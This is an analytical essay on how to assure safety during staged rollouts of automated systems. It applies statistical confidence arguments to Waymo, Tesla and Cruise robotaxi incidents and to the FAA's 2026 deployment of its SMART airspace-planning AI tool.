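An assessor could plausibly be confident that a simple machine in a controlled place, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues do not expect that confidence for a self-driving car in ordinary traffic. The assessor can instead claim a very low failure rate for the car, provided the planned operation is short enough for that rate to add almost no risk. If the claimed rate is one accident in 100 million kilometres, test cars covering a million kilometres in total would have about a 1% chance of an accident. The simpler formula is still a fair approximation at that distance, but not over much longer ones.

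The result also depends heavily on P, and engineers have been badly wrong about systems they had checked carefully. Bishop and colleagues note that early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), they cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly an assessment before operation can fail.

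*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) argues that airliner certification already works somewhat like this. Flight tests might include only about 1,000 flights, while a successful type may make hundreds of millions over its lifetime. The tests and the development work need to support only the first six months of a small fleet, whose record then supports the next six months of a larger one. This description seems fair, but the 737 MAX had been in service for about 17 months before its first fatal crash, which shows that a growing fleet with a clean record can still have a fault that its makers should have found on the ground.

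Koopman criticised this kind of reasoning in a later talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022). He argued that relying on a clean test record exposes road users to undue risk, even when combined with an argument that the system is probably perfect, and that phased releases do the same. He proposed building confidence in the safety case instead. The formula supports part of his criticism, because if P is zero, the worst-case chance of surviving the next step is also zero, however long the clean record. The safety case has to supply P, and the organisation should keep checking that case as operation reveals which assumptions were wrong.

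Past operation is weaker evidence of safety in new conditions. Bishop and colleagues point out that a single test vehicle cannot sample every region where a fleet will operate. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much an old record can still help. In its example, the assessor starts 80% confident that the system meets a strict target and 90% confident that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, the assessor is 84.4% confident in a looser safety claim. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises this only to about 89.9%, and more of them would add little.

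### Waymo: removing drivers, then removing conditions

Waymo first ran cars with nobody behind the wheel on public roads in Arizona in 2017, and opened driverless rides to the general public there in 2020. It has since expanded city by city, but had to reverse some of that expansion in 2026.

Waymo began service in a 60-square-mile part of San Antonio in February. On 20 April, an empty car detected a flooded road, slowed down and drove on, and the water swept it into a creek. Waymo then tightened its weather restrictions and recalled the software in nearly 3,800 cars (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026). By mid-May the cars were driving in the city again, but without passengers (Pope and Salazar, *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles*, 2026). Customers returned only in September, after Waymo changed the software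 to improve how the cars detect floods and react to changing weather (CultureMap San Antonio, *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident*, 2026). On 14 October Waymo opened the service to anyone with its app.

Waymo also stopped using freeways for about two months because of problems in construction zones. In a post quoted by Barmann (2026) in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, one passenger said his car had driven through cones and away from police. KPRC AM 950's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reports that the cars returned to freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles after a software update.

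Both withdrawals were well targeted because Waymo stopped driving in the conditions its cars had handled badly and kept operating elsewhere. Driving without passengers was also a sensible intermediate stage, although it did not protect other road users. The timing was weaker, since floodwater had already stranded another Waymo car in San Antonio earlier in April. A rule to stop driving in heavy rain after one such incident could have kept the second car out of the creek.

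### Tesla: a clean record and large steps

Tesla started a limited robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety operator in each car, and removed the operators in January 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*. But outsiders had trouble telling which stage the service had reached. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet seemed to have only just begun operating fully autonomously. By late 2026, Tesla also ran limited services in other Texas cities and in Florida. In the San Francisco Bay Area, people still drove the cars because Tesla lacked permits for driverless passenger service.

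Tesla reported no injuries in about 3.1 million driverless miles between 22 January and 18 October. It estimated that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over that distance, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). If that estimate is right, human drivers would match Tesla's record only about once in 9,000 tries, so luck is a poor explanation. But UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) says the cars mainly use low-speed routes and mostly avoid highways. If human drivers would average only two injury crashes over the same distance on those routes, they would have none about one time in seven.

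The total also includes few miles in difficult conditions, with only 113,000 driven in rain. At Tesla's own estimated human rate, people would have caused about a third of one injury crash on average over that distance, so the clean record is almost no evidence of how safe the cars are in rain.

Tesla's steps were large by the standard of confidence bootstrapping. In July the company had logged about 380,000 driverless miles, and it added roughly seven times as many over the next three months. Even with 90% prior confidence that the cars had no faults that would injure people, the worst-case chance of getting through that step without an injury was about 93%. With 50% prior confidence, it was about 62%. Getting through it without an injury is evidence in Tesla's favour, but it does not show that the step was cautious. Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs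 shock flip* (2026) reports that Tesla's registered robotaxis in Texas rose from 42 in late May to 1,302 on 10 November, though some may not have been carrying passengers.

Tesla said its first 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles had "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an article written with AI, counts 22 robotaxi crash reports in the federal regulator's file in July and 43 by autumn. The median speed was 1 mph, and some of the cars may have had safety monitors. The crashes may well have been trivial, but a company should define "notable" before it starts counting. Otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether the company left out an incident because it was harmless or because it was embarrassing.

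### Cruise: when the feedback failed

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, which is usually a safe response to a crash. The car dragged her about 20 feet, injuring her further.

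California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars. It later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

California had already tried a smaller restriction in August 2023, when the department asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. This exposed fewer people to the cars but left the software in service, including the fault that nobody had yet noticed. Positive trust balance depends on honest feedback, so Cruise's conduct after the October crash was a reason to withdraw permission even before engineers had determined how dangerous the cars were. A regulator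 that relies on a developer's reports should be able to obtain the raw recordings itself.

### Rules for stopping

An organisation should choose its stopping thresholds before each stage, when it has less to lose by stopping. Suppose the arrivals tool is allowed to make at most four dangerous suggestions in a million. The organisation could decide to withdraw it after nine in any test period of a million suggestions. A tool exactly at the limit would reach nine by chance about 2% of the time, while a tool making dangerous suggestions at three times that rate would reach nine about 85% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more tools that exceed the limit but also withdraw more that meet it.

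One serious accident early in operation should normally be enough to withdraw the system. In the simplest form of confidence bootstrapping, a single mishap destroys all confidence in the system because it proves that the system has a dangerous fault. This rule is too strict for a large fleet of cars, which will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe. But applying it would have grounded the 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash, more than four months before the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

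Near misses are usually more common than accidents, so they give earlier warning. The organisation should investigate them even if staff corrected the problem easily. A fall in reports is reassuring only if staff are still looking for near misses and feel safe reporting them. A fault can also kill someone without causing a near miss first, so a low count cannot replace the other evidence.

After an update, the new version should go back at least to shadow mode and run beside the old one. Every log entry should identify the version and the conditions. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a proof that, after a failure is repaired, it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes, and assume the repair changed nothing, than to discard the earlier results and restart the test. A developer who restarted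 after every failure could keep making ineffective repairs until one test happened to go well.

An organisation can realistically withdraw the system only if staff can run the operation without it. A robotaxi passenger can usually take another taxi, but a nationwide routing tool such as SMART would be harder to replace. Suppose controllers can handle 30 arrivals an hour by themselves and 36 with the tool. If airlines schedule 36 an hour, switching the tool off leaves 18 aircraft waiting after three hours. During the early stages, the organisation should keep traffic at a level staff can manage alone, or have a rehearsed plan for reducing it quickly. It also needs enough staff who still practise the old method.

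Someone must have the authority to withdraw the system immediately, including at night and at weekends. That person should not have a bonus or budget that depends on the rollout, and should be able to act on a credible suspicion without first proving the cause. Restarting the system should be harder than stopping it, and a different person should have to approve the restart after reviewing what went wrong, what changed and how the new version performed at the earlier stage.

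## A worked case: the FAA's SMART tool in 2026

The FAA began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington on 21 September 2026, at the start of a planned 90-day validation. On day 50 it extended the tool to the whole country. Nobody has publicly linked SMART to an accident. The dispute is about whether the FAA had enough evidence to expand it so soon, and how much evidence a tool needs if it only helps to plan traffic.

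### What SMART does

SMART draws on about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing. It predicts where traffic will exceed capacity and recommends other routes or departure times. Its main users are traffic managers, who plan the flow of flights across a region, rather than the controllers who talk to pilots. *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* (Davis, NewsNation) describes it as predictive AI, not generative AI. MeriTalk reports that some members of Congress fear it could "hallucinate safety-critical information". A predictive tool is more likely to make a bad forecast, such as predicting that a gap between two storms will stay open longer than it does.

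SMART is part of a larger system called Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which will replace the decades-old software that the FAA uses to balance traffic with capacity. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced a single contract with Air Space Intelligence for both, so the often-quoted price of $875 million covers FMDS as well as SMART.

According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the tool's data and send recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to local air traffic facilities, whose managers decide whether to use them.

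SMART also advises airlines. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said in October that the tool would "provide recommendations to the airlines on their own schedules", as quoted in CAPA's *FAA Administrator* (2026). In December he told Congress that the FAA was validating it with airlines to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit. The FAA seems to have said less about who checks this advice before an airline acts on it.

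### The record from June to December

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 June | The FAA announces the 12-year contract |
| 14 September | The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reports on the FAA's modernisation programme |
| 21 September | Limited use begins around Washington's three main airports |
| 9 October | More than two dozen lawmakers ask the FAA to pause SMART |
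| 13 October | 23 House Democrats ask GAO to audit SMART and FMDS |
| 10 November | The FAA expands SMART to all 22 en route centres, which manage high-altitude traffic |
| 13 November | A telecommunications fault halts departures nationwide |
| 24 November | 24 House Democrats ask for the validation data by 30 November |
| 1 December | Bedford tells a House subcommittee that validation is continuing |

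As of early December, the FAA does not appear to have published a safety assessment of SMART or its answers to either letter. The 90-day period ends on 20 December. According to MeriTalk, the September GAO report found broader weaknesses in how the FAA plans its modernisation. Those weaknesses are a reason for closer scrutiny, but not evidence about how well SMART works.

The launch also differed from the original plan. Broderick reports in *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* that, as of June, the FAA planned to start in high-altitude airspace and expand as it validated the process. Flying Magazine's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* gives the lower limit as 24,000 feet. Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues* quotes Steve Fulton, an FAA adviser, as saying that airlines and other operators were telling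 the agency "You're going too fast". The FAA kept to its September date but limited the launch to the Washington region. It is unclear whether the altitude limit still applied there.

### Authority

SMART nominally has the lowest degree of authority. The FAA says the tool cannot take control of an aircraft, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it essentially "dumb AI" in an interview that Shepardson reported for Reuters.

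Before the FAA chose a supplier, Duffy had described a tool that worked more closely with controllers. He said a controller would "get a notice" up to two hours before a conflict, suggesting a slight change to one aircraft's path (AeroXplorer, *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies*). The present arrangement is more cautious because the advice goes first to people who are not busy keeping aircraft apart.

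Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, does not accept the FAA's assurance that SMART plays no part in moment-to-moment control. According to MeriTalk, he said on 1 December that aviation labour groups were saying the opposite. The controllers' union has said publicly only that it cannot judge the tool's effect on its members because it has no role in the project.

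Nobody outside the FAA knows how often staff accept SMART's recommendations. If they accept half and can explain why they rejected the rest, people are still making the decisions. If they accept 99%, the tool may be very good, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. If the FAA published the acceptance rate, outsiders couldn't tell from it alone which explanation was right, but they would know whether to investigate.

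### How severe an error could be

The FAA argues that a bad recommendation causes delay, not danger. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) reports that a participant in the project said in May that it was not focused on "safety critical functions". The FAA's argument is convincing for a single flight. If SMART sends an aircraft the long way round a storm, the aircraft arrives late. If SMART suggests a route through the storm, a reviewer, an airline dispatcher, a controller or the pilot can object.

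An error that affects many flights at once is harder to dismiss. If staff send dozens of flights towards a gap between storms that closes early, controllers will very probably keep them apart, but they will have more work and less room for mistakes. On the severity scale for aircraft systems, which does not formally apply here, a significant rise in workload is enough for a failure to be rated major.

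The FAA's official fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, acknowledges a link between planning and safety. It states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated and that SMART "helps them do that." This implies that a bad plan can make their job harder. The FAA may have analysed this hazard and found it tolerable, but it has not published an analysis.

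### What the tests and the 180 reroutes show

Davis reports that officials say SMART went through phased operational testing, staff training and assessments before it expanded beyond Washington. Nelson points out in *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers* that the union's absence from the tests does not contradict this. The missing information is what the FAA tested, under what conditions and with what results. The October letter published by the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026) sensibly asks for results in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages.

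Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines were sceptical at first of an earlier tool from the same supplier, and it took a while to convince them that it would not "run rogue", an airline official told OPB (*The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, 2026). Their acceptance is evidence that professionals find the software useful, but not that it is ready for a national role.

At the December hearing, Bedford cited a day when nineteen flights bound for Reagan National airport had to divert because a storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. If so, working without the tool has drawbacks too, since diversions add work for crews and controllers. The FAA could check the claim by replaying that day in SMART with only the data available at the time. It should also replay storms that staff handled well, to see how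 often SMART would have moved flights needlessly.

According to the only published performance figures, SMART helped reroute 180 flights between 21 September and 10 November, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) notes that the FAA did not explain how it calculated the savings or what it compared them with.

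The 180 reroutes are very little evidence of safety. Even if none of them caused a safety event, such as two aircraft coming closer than the rules allow, the formula for test length gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 180 reroutes, or 1.7%, would cause one. AeroXplorer puts US traffic at more than 45,000 flights a day. If SMART rerouted 1% of them, that rate would mean seven or eight safety events every day. The 180 reroutes cannot rule this out, though nobody thinks the tool is that dangerous.

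Even the 1.7% upper limit holds only if the reroutes were independent, which is unlikely because one storm can affect many flights. If the 180 flights came from 30 separate episodes of bad weather, the FAA has at most 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 10% per episode. Episodes are probably the better unit to count, because the most worrying error would affect many flights together.

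Waiting for more reroutes would not solve the problem soon. To show that fewer than one reroute in a million causes a safety event, the FAA would need three million reroutes without one. That would take more than 2,000 years at the pace of the first 50 days, and about 18 years at 450 reroutes a day.

### Why the FAA's argument rests on separation

Instead of relying on such a count, the FAA argues that SMART runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres, and that controllers separate aircraft in the same way whether or not a plan came from SMART. If that is right, a planning error can cause a collision only if it gets past the controller and then the collision warnings in the cockpit, both of which have a far longer record than SMART.

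The FAA says, according to AVweb, that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This is a good kind of argument for a new tool, because engineers can check much of it without waiting for rare accidents. But SMART's advice still affects that system indirectly, since it changes which aircraft arrive in a controller's airspace and when. The FAA therefore has to show both that the software is isolated and that bad plans do not overload controllers.

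| Part of the argument | Evidence that would test it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| SMART cannot alter controllers' systems | An independent inspection of the network connections | Any route by which it changes a controller's display without a person entering the change |
| Bad plans do not overload controllers | Traffic in each block of airspace, with and without SMART's advice, in similar weather | More overloads when staff follow the advice |
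| Reviewers catch bad advice | Planted errors at each stage of review, in a simulator | Later reviewers who catch few of the errors that earlier ones missed |
| Staff can manage without SMART | Rehearsed shutdowns on busy days | Controllers left with more traffic than they can handle |

Overloads are much more common than collisions, so comparing traffic could give an answer quickly. Suppose a block of airspace normally exceeds its planned limit in 2% of busy hours. A thousand busy hours would contain about 20 overloads, and it would be easy to notice if the tool doubled that number. The FAA already collects traffic data, so it could probably make this comparison without a new trial.

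### Whether people can override it

Three stages of review should provide strong protection, because a local manager can decline a recommendation and keep the existing plan. Reviewers also usually have time to think, since SMART works hours or days ahead. In these respects, SMART is far easier to override than MCAS or Patriot.

How much protection the three stages add depends on whether each group checks the recommendations itself. If each group independently catches 90% of the bad recommendations that reach it, one in 1,000 gets through. If the first group still catches 90%, but the second and third assume it has done its job and catch only 20% each, about one in 16 gets through.

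SMART's design may also make independent checking harder. According to the FAA's fact sheet, airlines and the FAA often plan from different data, and SMART will give them a "single shared real-time picture". This should prevent confusion and wasted effort, but if the weather forecast in SMART is wrong, everyone who reviews the plan may be looking at the same wrong forecast. Reviewers therefore need easy access to at least one source outside the tool.

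Accounts of the training differ. According to the October letter, frontline safety workers heard about the launch only days ahead or not at all. Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* reports that Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, said he had learned that controllers received no training before the launch. The differing accounts could both be true if the FAA trained the specialists who use SMART but not the controllers who receive the resulting traffic. Controllers might not need to operate the tool, but they should know when a plan came from it and how to report a bad one.

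The letter also asks whether controllers and traffic managers can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and whether anyone records these decisions. Without such records, the FAA cannot learn from rejected recommendations.

For now, staff can probably fall back on the older traffic management software if SMART fails, but that will become harder as FMDS replaces the older software. According to CNA, lawmakers asked in November what backup exists for a SMART outage. The answer will matter more in later stages.

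### Who approved it

Because the FAA is both operator and overseer, no outside regulator had to approve SMART. The October letter asks who made the formal decision to put SMART into service, whether officials completed and signed a safety risk document, and whether they skipped or shortened any step in the agency's own procedures to meet the September date. It offers no evidence that they did. The FAA could answer most of these questions by publishing documents it should already have.

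According to the letter, White House budget office rules treat AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. Such AI needs testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and adequate training for operators. If the department decided that SMART falls outside this category because it only plans traffic, the letter says there must be a written determination. The department should therefore have a document explaining its decision whether or not it classified SMART as high-impact.

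Bedford told Congress that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the project. An embedded officer knows the tool well and can notice problems early, but cannot replace a reviewer outside the project who can refuse approval. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that Beyer asked for independently verified testing and feedback from controllers, and that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries. A GAO audit would bring in outsiders, but GAO can only report what it finds, and the lawmakers who requested the audit set no deadline.

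### Expanding on day 50

Bedford explained the expansion by saying that aviation companies wanted to test SMART on routes outside the capital region. There is a sound reason to test more widely, since fifty autumn days around Washington include no Rocky Mountain blizzards and few of the summer thunderstorms that cause some of the worst delays. If a tool's errors cause only delay, trying it in more places sooner is a reasonable way to learn.

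But the lawmakers had understood that the 90-day evaluation would come before any national rollout. The FAA expanded SMART early, so the evaluation runs alongside the expansion instead of being a condition for it. When Congress asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready, Bedford described the safety officer and the tool's separation from controllers' systems, which are safeguards rather than tests that SMART could fail.

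The FAA could have gained experience with new weather by adding three or four centres with different climates. It could also have run the tool in shadow mode at all 22 centres while the Washington trial finished. It may have had good reasons to expand nationally instead, such as that long flights cross several centres, but it has not given them publicly. In August, Duffy planned to finish the rollout in stages by spring 2027, according to Infobae, so the FAA still has time to set conditions for the remaining stages.

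The November letter also mentions reports that the FAA may have punished staff for warning that such a rapid rollout was unsafe. CNA reports that the agency declined to comment and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly. The allegation is unproven, but if true, it would weaken every later claim that SMART is working well, because the FAA depends on its staff to report near misses.

### The ground stop of 13 November

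Three days after the expansion, a communications failure stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours. AVweb's *Senators Urge FAA to Pause Router Installations Following Ground Stop* reports that the failure disrupted radio communications and radar feeds at 17 of the 22 en route centres, and that airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights.

The FAA says SMART played no part in the ground stop, and the evidence supports this. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that Bedford told Congress a technician in Arkansas had forced through the installation of a router on a faulty fibre-optic line, which flooded the network with messages. His account rests on a preliminary analysis. The contractor, L3Harris, emphasised an incompatibility between two types of router, but it did not blame SMART either. The November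 letter mentions the ground stop as a reason for the public's loss of confidence. That is a fair comment on the FAA, but the timing of the ground stop is not evidence against SMART.

L3Harris said the incompatibility had gone unnoticed despite years of testing, and a fault at one site in Arkansas spread to most of the country. The FAA's networks therefore do not always contain faults as well as their designers expect, which is a good reason to test SMART's separation from controllers' systems on the live network as well as reviewing the design.

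### How far "untested" is a fair description

The lawmakers who wrote in November called SMART a "largely untested system". Taken literally, this is probably wrong, because airlines already use a related tool, the FAA says it ran its own tests, and staff worked with SMART around Washington for 50 days before its use expanded.

It is fairer to call the tool untested in its national role. Neither the airlines nor the Washington trial could show what happens when one tool advises on traffic across the whole country, and the FAA has published no test that does. It also has not published a maximum tolerable failure rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests were long enough.

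If the FAA's argument about separation is right, SMART may not need to meet a strict limit on its failure rate, and its testing so far could be adequate for a tool that only gives advice. That testing would not be adequate for a later version that sent route changes straight to controllers or pilots. "Unproven in public" is therefore a more accurate description than "untested", and the FAA could change that by releasing its safety assessment, the acceptance rate and the traffic data from the first 90 days.
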